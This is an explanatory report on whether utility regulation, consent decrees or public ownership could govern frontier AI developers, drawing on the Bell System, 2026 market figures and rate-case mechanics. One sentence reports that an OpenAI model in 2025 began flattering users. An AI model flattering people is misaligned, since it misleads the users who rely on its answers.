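# Regulated private monopolies and consent decrees as models for governing frontier AI

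## Arrangements between private ownership and state control

The United States has used regulated private monopolies and consent decrees to control important companies without owning them. A regulated monopoly is a private company that the state shields from competition, or tolerates as sole supplier, in return for public control of its prices, service or conduct. A consent decree is a settlement between the government and a defendant that a court enters as its judgment and can enforce. The American telephone system ran as a regulated monopoly for most of the twentieth century, and from 1956 it was also under a consent decree.

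Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, has revived interest in arrangements between private ownership and state control. A handful of private companies, the frontier developers, build these models. Many officials and executives now speak of strategic AI, a technology on which national security and economic power depend, and some of them doubt that the law for ordinary companies is enough to govern it. Nationalisation is the obvious alternative, but most of the American experience is with arrangements between ordinary company law and nationalisation.

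### From the ordinary company to the state enterprise

Shareholders own an ordinary company and elect its board, and its managers choose what to build and what to charge. The company may use patents to keep rivals from copying an invention, but antitrust law bars it from monopolising a market by shutting rivals out. An official who wants to stop one of its projects has to find a law the project breaks.

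A regulated utility also belongs to investors, who elect its board, but a public commission must approve its prices and can make it serve customers it might prefer to turn away. These rules are part of public utility regulation, the body of law that sets prices, service duties and investment rules for essential private services such as power and telephony. In exchange, the company often receives a legal monopoly, which exists because law or government policy excludes rivals, regardless of production costs. The commission can also block a project by refusing a permit for a new line or plant, or by refusing to let the company charge customers for it.

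The definition of a public utility is loose. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) lists railways, pipelines, telegraphs and banks, but also grain elevators, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses. Legislators and courts reasoned by analogy. The typical candidate sold a service on which many other activities depended, in a market where competition was weak. One or a few firms might be able to meet the whole demand efficiently, the service might gain value with every new user, or customers might find it hard to switch. AI could easily be called a utility under such a loose test, but the label would not settle which rules should apply, since each sector received its own mix.

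A consent decree settles a government lawsuit, usually one brought under the antitrust laws. The company accepts limits on its conduct, or even on its structure, to avoid a verdict. Its owners keep their shares and still elect the board, but a judge gains the power to punish breaches of the decree. The government can use the decree to stop a project only if the company has agreed not to undertake it, however unwise the project may be.

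A chartered corporation, which is rarer, is a private company created by a special statute that sets its task, ownership and board. Congress chartered the satellite company Comsat this way in 1962, and the president named a few of its directors. In a state enterprise, the government is the owner. A current example is the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal electricity producer. The president nominates its directors and the Senate confirms them.

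| Arrangement | Who owns it | Who sets prices | Who appoints the board | Who may exclude rivals | Who can stop a project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary company | Private investors | The company | Shareholders | The company, through patents and similar rights only | The company; a court or agency if the project breaks a general law |
| Regulated utility | Private investors | A commission, on the company's proposal | Shareholders | The state, through exclusive franchises or licences | The company or the commission |
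| Company under a consent decree | Private investors | The company, unless a regulator or the decree limits it | Shareholders | The company, within the limits of the decree | The company; the court if the decree bars the project |
| Chartered corporation | Private investors, on terms in the statute | The company or a regulator, depending on the statute | Shareholders, sometimes with the president | Congress, by statute | The company, Congress or an agency named in the statute |
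| State enterprise | The state | The enterprise or the government | The government | The state, by law | The government |

Real companies combine features of these types, and ownership alone does not determine how much control the state has. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority sets its own electricity prices through its board, while a private power company has to ask a commission. Still, the first three arrangements in the table differ from the rest because shareholders alone choose the directors. The state therefore has to act from outside the company, where it is easier to forbid something than to get it done.

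### The Bell System

The Bell System, the group of companies that ran most of the American telephone network, provides the longest record of these arrangements. American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T), a holding company, owned the other companies' shares and managed the group. Regional operating companies provided local service, and Long Lines, a department of AT&T, carried calls between regions. Western Electric made the equipment, from telephones to switchboards, and Bell Labs did the research.

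The group controlled almost the entire market. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that in 1956 AT&T owned or controlled 98% of the facilities for long-distance service and 85% of those for local service. The operating companies bought all their equipment from Western Electric, so Western Electric made more than 90% of the telephone equipment produced in the country. The operating companies also refused to connect telephones made by anyone else, so a rival manufacturer would have had almost no customers, even for a better telephone.

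Bell was also one of the great research organisations of its time. Bell Labs employed 6,000 people in 1950. A third of them were professional scientists and engineers, about 1% of the US total. Its staff produced the transistor in 1947, information theory in 1948 and the solar cell in 1954. Any criticism of the Bell monopoly has to take these achievements into account, but they are a reason to copy it only if they can be shown to have depended on the monopoly.

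AT&T fended off antitrust action in 1913 with the Kingsbury Commitment, a letter from one of its vice presidents to the attorney general. The company promised to sell its stake in the telegraph company Western Union, to stop buying competing telephone companies without federal approval and to let independent companies use its long-distance lines. The federal government took control of the network in August 1918, during the First World War, and returned it a year later; shareholders kept their shares throughout. The Communications Act of 1934 put interstate service under a new agency, the Federal Communications Commission. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The consent decree that ended the case in 1956 let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license its patents and confined it to telecommunications. A second suit, filed in 1974, led to the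 decree of 1982, under which AT&T gave up its local operating companies. Congress replaced that decree with statutory rules in the Telecommunications Act of 1996.

### The frontier developers in late 2026

No AI company has a market share close to the one Bell had. Three companies have led the field: Anthropic with its Claude models, Google with Gemini, and OpenAI with ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.

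Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*) and closed its first day of trading at roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*). On 4 December its shares stood 45% above the offer price (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*), which implies a value of about $2.2 trillion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reached $4 trillion in January (Axios, 2026, *Alphabet is Wall Street's AI darling*), though that figure also covers search, advertising and other businesses. OpenAI is still private and plans to list in 2027, so its value depends on what investors will agree to. Its latest target, reduced from an earlier one, was $1.25 trillion (Pejic, 2026, *The Anthropic IPO turned AI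 into a two-horse race*).

Pejic thinks OpenAI is losing its lead. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter against OpenAI's $10 billion, and it receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, accounting differences aside. Forlini adds that OpenAI's annualised revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months. But it seems too early to dismiss OpenAI as a competitor. Pejic concedes that ChatGPT still dominates among consumers, and one of Forlini's sources put the money on OpenAI's balance sheet at $130 billion.

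Several other large companies also build models. Meta has Llama and SpaceX has Grok. Amazon brought out Ergo in early December, its first open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone may download. (Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model; whoever has a copy can run the model.)

Google has the structure most like Bell's. It designs its own chips, runs its own data centres, trains its own models and distributes them through its own search engine and phones. Anthropic and OpenAI have to raise or borrow huge sums to keep up. Ortutay reported that Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the coming years. It is not yet profitable under standard accounting rules.

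### Why people call AI a utility

Spending on that scale is one reason why executives have started to describe AI as a utility. At an infrastructure summit in March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a future in which "intelligence is a utility, like electricity or water", and people buy it from OpenAI on a meter. IBTimes UK's *BlackRock Summit Bombshell* interpreted this as charging by the unit instead of by subscription. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* explained the reasoning that computing power is finite, so companies will have to raise prices or leave demand unmet unless they build much more of it.

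Altman was talking about billing and construction. In a legally regulated utility, a commission sets the price per unit, and Altman did not invite that in his reported remarks. Gizmodo suspected a quiet request for subsidy, and recalled that OpenAI's finance chief had earlier spoken of a federal "backstop" for its data centres, a suggestion company executives later withdrew. Gizmodo's reading goes somewhat beyond what Altman said.

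Some on the left use the same comparison to support different demands. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, a 2025 essay in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*, cited dangerous capabilities and job losses, and called for public regulation of AI and a public jobs programme.

A third group of proposals borrows from regulators outside the utility tradition. In the summer of 2026 the US government twice restricted or delayed access to new models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. Around the same time, the heads of the three leading developers each published a plan for oversight, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compared. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a model's release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, like the one that polices American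 stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposes an American-led international forum, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify companies and countries.

As Axios describes them, all three plans cover the release of dangerous models and do not regulate companies' prices, profits or boards. They could still affect who competes, because a rule that bars uncertified models from the market also excludes companies that cannot afford certification. Start-ups and open-source developers would find certification harder than Google would, since they have far fewer lawyers. Critics therefore warn of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

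### Sanders's proposal for public ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has gone furthest towards state ownership. His *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, announced on 18 June 2026, would levy a one-time tax of 50% on the equity of large AI companies, payable in shares. According to the official summary, the tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, data centres, computing infrastructure or advanced robotics. It would therefore cover many firms that train no frontier models. Companies with other lines of business would have 90 days to separate them. A public fund managed by a seven-member commission would hold the shares. The president would nominate the members from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could come from any one party, and one seat would be reserved for an expert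 in AI safety.

Bernie Sanders's proposal stops short of full state ownership, since private investors would keep half the shares. With the other half, the commission could normally defeat a shareholders' resolution but could not pass one alone. Sanders mainly wants the power to block, and his Senate office said in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission would use its shares to stop decisions that hurt the public. However, shareholders do not usually vote on whether to train or release a model, so in practice the commission would have to work through the directors it helped to elect.

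The financial side looks weaker. Sanders's office valued the fund at $7 trillion and promised an annual dividend of 5%, or a little over $1,000 for each American, which comes to $350 billion a year. The fund could not sell its shares (Roll Call, *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, 2026), so the money would have to come from dividends the companies paid. Sanders acknowledged that many of them make no profit.

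Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Ortutay reported that by November investors were worried about a Democratic-led Congress in 2027, which would remove that obstacle, though the president could still veto the bill. Donald Trump may be less hostile to the general idea than expected, since in June he spoke of schemes in which "pieces could be given to the American public". OpenAI has suggested a public wealth fund, and Anthropic has proposed national funds with stakes in AI. Giving the public a share of the profits has supporters in both parties and in the industry. The main disagreement is over whether the public's shares should carry a say in what the companies build.

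### Three aims

One can judge each arrangement by how well it serves three aims: safety and security, fair access and prices, and continued innovation. Safety and security require someone who can block the release of a dangerous model and protect its weights from thieves and hostile governments. Fair access and prices matter because a supplier can harm a business that depends on its model by overcharging it, cutting it off or favouring a competitor. Continued innovation covers the developers' own research and the work of outsiders who build on it.

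Utility law has long experience with the last two. According to Sitaraman, its goals include reliable service, an end to monopoly prices and to favouritism among customers, and investment by the businesses that use the service. Telephone regulators did not have to consider whether subscribers might use the network to design a virus, so aviation or defence contracting may offer better precedents for that kind of safety.

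The aims also conflict. A developer that publishes its model's weights gives outsiders the widest possible access and a free starting point for their own research, but no commission, court or owner can take the model back afterwards.

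## Whether frontier AI is a natural monopoly

The usual argument for a regulated monopoly is that one firm can supply the whole market at lower total cost than two or more firms could, which makes the market a natural monopoly. If frontier AI is such a market, some of what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI spend on competing with each other is wasted, and the competition may end with a single firm that has to be regulated. If it is not, protecting one company would sacrifice the benefits of competition for very little in return.

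### Subadditive costs

Economists call the condition subadditivity. Write C(q) for the cost of producing a quantity q. Costs are subadditive when

C(q₁ + q₂) < C(q₁) + C(q₂)

for any two positive quantities, so that splitting the output between two firms always costs more than leaving it with one.

AI models fit a very simple case of natural monopoly. Suppose training a model costs F and answering each query costs c, regardless of volume. One company that answers all q₁ + q₂ queries spends F + c(q₁ + q₂). If two companies each train a model and split the queries, they spend F + cq₁ and F + cq₂, or 2F + c(q₁ + q₂) in total. The second company adds exactly F to the total cost, however the queries are divided.

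On these assumptions, frontier AI passes the test, but so does anything else that is costly to create and cheap to copy, such as a novel or an accounting program. It would pass even if F were one dollar. The size of F relative to the market is far more informative than the label "natural monopoly." Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year on AI, and each company has to spend $5 billion a year on training to keep up. A second company then duplicates spending equal to 5% of the market. If training costs $50 billion a year instead, the duplicated spending equals half the market.

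| Yearly training cost per company | Duplicated by two companies, as a share of a $100 billion market | Duplicated by four companies |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| $5 billion | 5% | 15% |
| $50 billion | 50% | 150% |

Four companies that each spent $50 billion could not cover even their training costs, so some would have to merge or close.

Competition can make up for a waste of 5%. Lower prices alone offset little of it, because most of a price cut is a transfer from the company to its customers. But if the industry's running costs were $60 billion and the fear of losing customers led engineers to cut them by a tenth, the saving would be $6 billion, more than the second training bill. Better models would also be a benefit, though one that is harder to quantify.

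Running costs do not always stay constant, either. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a factory that can make all the ping-pong balls the world wants. Once demand outgrows it, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. The data centres that answer queries are somewhat like this, since two companies that split the customers evenly would each need about half the machines. Only the research and training share of Anthropic's $900 billion of commitments for computing power and infrastructure is therefore at risk of duplication, so the full figure overstates the waste from competition.

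### The argument for natural monopoly

Narechania's *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022) made the case that machine learning is a natural monopoly before ChatGPT existed. The argument has two main premises. First, training is expensive and answering a query is cheap, so the average cost of a query falls as a company answers more of them. Second, the first company in a market collects data from real customers before its rivals can, which lets it improve its product, attract more customers and collect still more data. In a passage that Goldstein and Salib quote, Narechania conceded a weakness in the first premise: writing software costs much more than distributing it, but that cost is trivial next to the cost of a power plant and an electric grid, so competition in software wastes less.

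Frontier training is no longer trivial by that standard. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) divides a developer's costs into pre-training, which creates a general model, fine-tuning, which adapts it to a particular use, and running costs. Pre-training is by far the most expensive step, and a company that has paid for it can enter many markets cheaply, because the same model can check code, edit prose and give health advice. Spending on computing power for frontier systems had grown about threefold a year for fifteen years. One estimate cited in the paper puts the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra at $130 million in 2023. At the same rate of growth, a comparable training run would cost about $4 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. A cost of $350 billion would make the natural-monopoly argument very hard to resist, unless sales grew almost as fast as costs.

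Even without data from chatbot users, a company that gathered its data early or owns a large platform may have an advantage that a new entrant cannot simply buy. Large technology companies already hold people's searches, emails and videos, while much of the open web is closing to newcomers. Korinek and Vipra cite a finding that 79% of American news sites blocked the programs OpenAI uses to collect text.

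*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) also covers the rest of the supply chain, which it divides into chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Very few companies control the first two layers. A related policy brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Sitaraman and Narechania), puts the chip designer Nvidia's share of the market for AI processors at 80 to 95%. Only TSMC and Samsung manufactured the most advanced chips, and both depended on machines that a single Dutch firm, ASML, sold for $150 million or more each. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominated cloud computing.

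This argument seems good for chips and clouds but weaker for models. A dominant chipmaker raises F for everyone, but it normally gains from having several developers bid for its products. A cloud company that also sells its own models has a clearer motive to squeeze out other developers, but rules separating the two businesses could address that without a finding of natural monopoly. Narechania and Sitaraman's case for acting early is more persuasive. They expect companies to use any delay to entrench themselves economically and politically, which would make regulation harder to pass.

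### The argument against

Goldstein and Salib accept that frontier models cost an enormous amount, but their main point is that a model slightly behind the frontier can be built without that expense and still take customers from the leaders. OpenAI spent over $100 million to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Late in 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek described V3, a much better model that had cost just over $5 million to train.

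They give two reasons why followers can do this. Improved methods halve the cost of training every eight months, and capability rises so slowly with computing power that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing. A follower who accepts slightly worse performance can therefore avoid most of the cost. They compare AI to a railway industry in which the cost of laying track halved every eight months, so that the first company's head start was worth little after a few years.

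The halving explains less than Goldstein and Salib suggest. A follower who waits six months would save only about 40%. Even over the roughly 21 months between GPT-4 and V3, the trend would have reduced a $100 million cost to about $16 million. DeepSeek's figure also omits the research that preceded the final run. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure has the same gap, and that anyone can now train a model like V3 for about $5 million because DeepSeek has done the research. That is a good reply for older models, but a company that wants to stay six months behind the frontier has to keep doing research.

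Some followers may also save money through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Leaders can try to prevent that, so fast-following might be less secure than it looks. The Chinese technology commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that American security agencies, Anthropic and OpenAI all stepped up their campaigns against distillation in the late summer and autumn of 2026. The Chinese company Moonshot nevertheless released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, which scored close to the best American models. Although it is only one model, 佘 takes it as a counterexample to the theory that Chinese developers owe everything to distillation.

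Goldstein and Salib think that a change in training methods has made Narechania's argument about data outdated. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a hard problem whose answer is easy to check, and training strengthens whatever reasoning led to the right answer. Developers most need a large supply of good problems and virtual environments, which their engineers can build without any customers. Giving users' preferences too much weight can even do harm, as OpenAI discovered in 2025 when one of its models began flattering users. However, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users, which would bring back Narechania's loop in a new form.

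Goldstein and Salib's last argument would hold even if AI were a natural monopoly. Drawing on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, they argue that innovation is greatest where companies face enough competition to push them to innovate but not so much that they cannot profit from the results. A frontier with about four companies, and followers a few months behind, may be close to that point. The leaders earn high profits for a short time and must innovate again to keep them. Under utility regulation, a commission would decide which improvements to pay for, but Goldstein and Salib doubt that anyone can forecast which research will succeed. They would do nothing about market power for now, though they favour regulating AI's dangers.

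This does not rule out subadditive costs, since a second training run still adds F. But if Goldstein and Salib are right, F is small compared with the market, and spending it a second time brings some benefit.

### The market in December 2026

The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is the most direct test of fast-following. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. By this measure, the lag grows by one day each day until a better open-weight model replaces the current one.

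Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, put the average since January 2026 at four months, compared with three in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones, where developers cannot see the questions in advance. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that leading open models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. All these comparisons exclude models that frontier developers have not released, so the true lag is probably longer.

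A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in quality. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Some of the increase may come from changes to the index, whose tests vary between versions, but the frontier had also moved, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led it.

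The closest follower is Chinese, which matters if the United States treats frontier AI as strategic. Banning Chinese models would increase the lag between the leaders and the next-best models available to American customers from about three months to about six. The US government therefore partly controls how much competition the leaders face.

Training costs are harder to estimate. The trend in Korinek and Vipra's paper implies that a frontier run will cost about $4 billion in 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in $108 billion a year at their third-quarter pace. One extra run would cost less than 4% of their combined sales, which is even more favorable to competition than the worked example above. But such estimates cover only the final run. They omit trial runs, salaries and failed ideas, and a developer may train several models in a year. If the full cost were ten times as large,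 duplicating it once would take more than a third of the two companies' sales.

The companies' losses suggest that their full costs are large. Goldstein and Salib attribute the losses mostly to spending on research and growth, and do not see them as a sign that earlier investments failed. They may well be right, but research is also a fixed cost. Rival companies duplicate it only when they try the same ideas, and outsiders cannot easily tell how often that happens.

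The evidence from prices is mixed. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text a little shorter than a word. According to Goldstein and Salib, the price of OpenAI's best model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million input tokens over about eight months of 2025. In October 2026, Willison reported that Moonshot charged $2 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as OpenAI charged for GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Opus therefore cost $4, more than three times the price of GPT-5 in August 2025. Opus 5.5 is a much better model and may cost more to run, but customers who want the best model can no longer assume that the price will fall each year.

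Low prices would give little support to Goldstein and Salib's argument, because fierce price competition is also what one would expect in the early years of a natural monopoly. Korinek and Vipra thought the 2024 market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of serving one more customer. Companies in that position never earn back their training costs. Sitaraman and Narechania recall that American railways competed fiercely on price after laying expensive track, and ended in bankruptcy or merger.

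Turnover among the leaders is better evidence that frontier AI is not a natural monopoly. At the end of 2023, products built on OpenAI's models, including Microsoft's, received 69% of spending on generative AI. Less than a year later, Korinek and Vipra counted 16 laboratories with models better than the original GPT-4. One of them, Elon Musk's xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. By late 2026 Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI in sales, despite ChatGPT's strong position with consumers. If a large user base were enough to produce the best model, OpenAI should have kept its lead. Anthropic's business customers may provide more useful data than consumers do, but that would mean a rival could overtake the incumbent by finding better customers. One account described the three American leaders as taking turns in first place that autumn, although Anthropic's models ranked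 first in both late October and early December.

On balance, the frontier in 2026 looks like a market with room for several companies, but perhaps not many. In an interview handout, *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Narechania describes a drive toward "a natural monopoly or natural oligopoly". Natural oligopoly fits the evidence better, and it gives a regulator no reason to choose a single company.

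### Sitaraman's test for a utility

Utility rules do not require a natural monopoly. Goldstein and Salib point out that airlines look like natural monopolies but turned out not to be. American regulators nonetheless governed them on public utility principles for a long time. Under the loose test that Sitaraman describes, a business can also qualify because of network effects, high switching costs, or a need for rival networks to connect. Another relevant factor is that utilities usually sell services rather than goods. Customers cannot stock up on a service or resell it, which gives the seller power over each buyer.

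Frontier models meet some of these conditions. Many businesses now depend on them, and access to a closed model is a service in Sitaraman's sense. An open-weight model is closer to a good, because anyone with a copy can run it for others. Network effects look weak, and rival models have little need to connect to each other. Telephone subscribers need to reach people on other networks, but someone who uses Claude loses nothing when a colleague prefers Gemini.

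Switching costs depend on the customer. Willison tried Kimi with a general-purpose command that works with any service built to OpenAI's interface, so switching took little more than typing a new address and model name. A bank that has tested one model for a year and built its software around it would find switching harder. Changing cloud providers is harder than changing models. Sitaraman and Narechania describe fees for moving data out, multi-year contracts, and staff who know only one provider's system. Judged by switching costs, the cloud is a stronger candidate for utility rules than the models that run on it.

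Scholars disagree about what "natural monopoly" means. McNish (2026) complains that theorists have defined it so narrowly that it became "a unicorn", and proposes a five-part test for deciding when to regulate something as one. Sitaraman reaches a similar conclusion by keeping the narrow definition and adding other grounds for regulation. Either approach could support, say, a duty on cloud companies to treat all AI developers alike, but neither shows that the state should keep new companies out.

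### Monopoly by law

A legal monopoly needs its own justification, because if one firm can serve a market much more cheaply than two, rivals will usually fail without a legal ban. Sitaraman and Narechania give three reasons Congress has restricted entry anyway. The first is safety, which raises the separate question of whether fewer developers would be more careful. The second is to prevent wasteful competition of the kind that ruined the railways, and they suggest that entry limits might help with this among AI models too. The third is universal service. Electricity costs more to deliver to a farm than to a city flat, so new companies would take the city customers and leave the established supplier with the farms. A regulator can prevent this by keeping new companies out and requiring the established one to serve everyone at averaged prices.

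The third ground hardly applies to AI, since answering a query from a farm costs about as much as answering one from a city. The second ground depends on how much research developers duplicate, and the evidence so far is too limited to justify a ban on new entrants.

American telephony shows how arguing that an industry is a natural monopoly can help make it a monopoly. Bell's main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the business. By 1907 they served about half the country's telephones. Bell refused to connect its competitors' lines to its own, so in many towns a shop had to rent two telephones to reach all its customers.

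Theodore Vail, who became president of AT&T that year, answered this with the slogan "One Policy, One System, Universal Service". Vail used "universal service" mainly to mean that every subscriber should be able to reach every other, not that every household should have a telephone. He accepted that a single system would have to be publicly regulated. In return, he argued, a company that served the whole community deserved protection from competitors who wanted only the profitable part.

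Needing two telephones was a real nuisance, but the cause was a network effect rather than the cost of production. Manual exchanges became more expensive per subscriber as they grew, because operators had to be able to connect each line to all the others. Congress could have required competing companies to connect their networks.

The Kingsbury Commitment of 1913 had restrained AT&T from buying its competitors, but Congress chose consolidation in the Willis-Graham Act of 1921. The act allowed telephone companies to merge with direct rivals, exempt from the antitrust laws, if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved, and the commission granted nearly all of AT&T's requests. Senators who backed the act had described telephoning as a natural monopoly. Many state commissions also refused permits to companies that wanted to open a second exchange in a town. By the early 1930s Bell owned about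 four-fifths of the country's telephones, and few places remained where anyone could observe what a competing exchange would charge.

Congress could do something similar for AI by exempting a merger of frontier developers from antitrust law, or by licensing only one or two of them. It would have more trouble keeping rivals out. Officials could keep a telephone company out by refusing permission for its poles and wires in American streets, but anyone can already download a model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. To give one developer a real monopoly, Congress would have to forbid Americans to run free models, and foreign companies could still use them.

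## How regulators set a monopoly's prices and profits

When a state keeps competitors out of a market, it removes the main check on what the remaining company can charge, so it usually controls the price too. American commissions do this through a proceeding called a rate case. They still use it for private utilities, which serve three quarters of the country's electricity and gas customers, according to *Rate of Return Regulation Revisited* (Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, 2025).

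### A rate case, step by step

A case normally begins when the company files for new prices and submits evidence of its costs. Customers can also start one. In July 1938 the cities of Cleveland and Akron complained to the Federal Power Commission about Hope Natural Gas, a Standard Oil subsidiary that sold West Virginia gas to distributors in Ohio and Pennsylvania. Hope challenged the commission's eventual order, and the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court, whose decision in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas Co.* (1944) contains figures for almost every step of the process.

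The commission picks a test year, a twelve-month period whose costs and sales it uses to estimate those of the years when the new prices will apply. For Hope it picked 1940. Its staff audit the test year's costs and adjust them for foreseeable changes. In Hope's case, they added $421,160 to expenses to cover higher wages, property taxes and exploration costs.

In the prudence review, the commission asks whether each cost was reasonable, and it can refuse to let the company charge customers for any that was not. *Capture or contract* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) cites a study of nuclear power in the 1980s which found that when regulators did not let some utilities recover the full cost of their nuclear plants, other owners of nuclear plants in the same state also reduced their investment.

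The commission then works out the rate base, the value of the capital equipment on which a regulated company may earn a return. Hope had paid $52.0 million for the property it used in interstate business. The commission subtracted $22.3 million for wear and for gas already extracted, then added $4.1 million for working capital, unused gas land and future additions, which gave a rate base of $33.7 million.

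The allowed return is the percentage profit on the rate base that the regulator lets the company earn. It has to cover interest on the company's debt and a return to its shareholders, and utilities typically raise about half their money from each. The interest is easy to look up, but the commission has to estimate the return shareholders require. A common method, the capital asset pricing model, starts with the interest rate on safe government bonds and adds a premium for risk. Suppose those bonds pay 4%, investors expect the stock market to earn five percentage points more, and the company's shares swing twice as much as the market. Shareholders would then require 4% + 2 × 5%, or 14%. If the company pays 6% on its debt and raises half its money that way, its overall cost of capital is 10%. Companies and consumer groups use such models with different assumptions, and the commission has to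 choose between their estimates. Regulators can allow less than a company requests, as when Hope Natural Gas asked for at least 8% and was allowed 6.5%.

These figures add up to the revenue requirement, the amount the company may collect in a year:

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Depreciation is the part of the equipment's cost that the company charges to each year of the equipment's life. For Hope, the first three items came to $13.5 million and the return to $2.2 million, so the requirement was about $15.7 million. Hope's existing prices brought in $3.6 million more than that, and the commission ordered the company to lower them.

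The last step is to set the tariff, the list of prices that will raise the required revenue. American Affairs, a policy journal, describes the calculation as "one big division problem", the company's costs divided by its sales. Hope's price to its largest customer fell from 36.5 to 29.5 cents per thousand cubic feet of gas. Prices usually stay in force until the next case, which may be three to five years away.

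### The constitutional floor

The Constitution does not let the government take private property without compensation, and a very low regulated price can amount to a taking. Hope argued that its property was worth far more than it had paid. It estimated that rebuilding the property would cost $97 million, and claimed a rate base of $66 million after depreciation. An appeals court agreed that the commission should have used the property's "present fair value".

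The Supreme Court rejected this as circular. A working company's value depends on the prices it can charge, so regulators cannot use that value to set the prices. The Court also declined to prescribe any other formula, holding that flaws in the method did not matter if the overall result was reasonable.

A reasonable result gives shareholders a return similar to what they could earn on investments of similar risk, and it should keep the company financially sound and able to raise money. The Court held that the Constitution requires no more than the Natural Gas Act did, so this standard became the constitutional floor for regulated prices. The standard does not guarantee a profit, since a company may fail to attract enough customers even at a fair price. Hope was not at risk of this, having earned back its investors' money nearly seven times over four decades.

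Shares in an AI company such as Anthropic are valuable because investors expect enormous profits. A commission that followed *Hope* could base the company's allowed profits on what it had paid for its equipment and ignore the share price. Shareholders might lose most of their money and still have a weak constitutional claim, provided the company could go on raising capital. They would therefore have strong reason to fight a law imposing this kind of regulation before it passed.

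### A hypothetical AI tariff

Suppose a commission regulated a single AI company with operating costs of $20 billion, depreciation of $15 billion and taxes of $2 billion (all figures here are invented). The commission allows a 10% return on the company's $60 billion rate base, which comes to $6 billion. The company may then collect $43 billion to cover its costs and return. If it expects to sell 43 quadrillion tokens, the price is $1 per million.

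Suppose the company wants to spend another $6 billion before its next case, either on chips that last four years or on a year's pay for safety staff. The table excludes the cost of running the chips and any change in taxes.

| $ billion, except the price | Starting case | $6bn more chips | $6bn more safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.0 |
| Depreciation | 15.0 | 16.5 | 15.0 |
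| Taxes | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rate base | 60.0 | 66.0 | 60.0 |
| Return at 10% | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.0 |
| Revenue requirement | 43.0 | 45.1 | 49.0 |
| Price per million tokens | $1.00 | $1.05 | $1.14 |

Knowledge Problem's *Paying for Power in the Age of AI* explains that a utility recovers its prudent operating costs but earns a return only on the capital it has invested. Customers eventually repay the money spent on both the chips and the staff, but only the chips raise the permitted return, by $600 million.

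The timing of rate cases makes hiring safety staff even less attractive. If the company hired them just after a rate case, the price would stay at $1 until the next one, and the $6 billion cost would wipe out its entire return. If it dismissed $1 billion worth of existing safety staff, it would keep the $1 billion. Economists generally like this delay, known as regulatory lag, because it gives a utility a reason to cut waste, but it rewards cuts to useful work equally.

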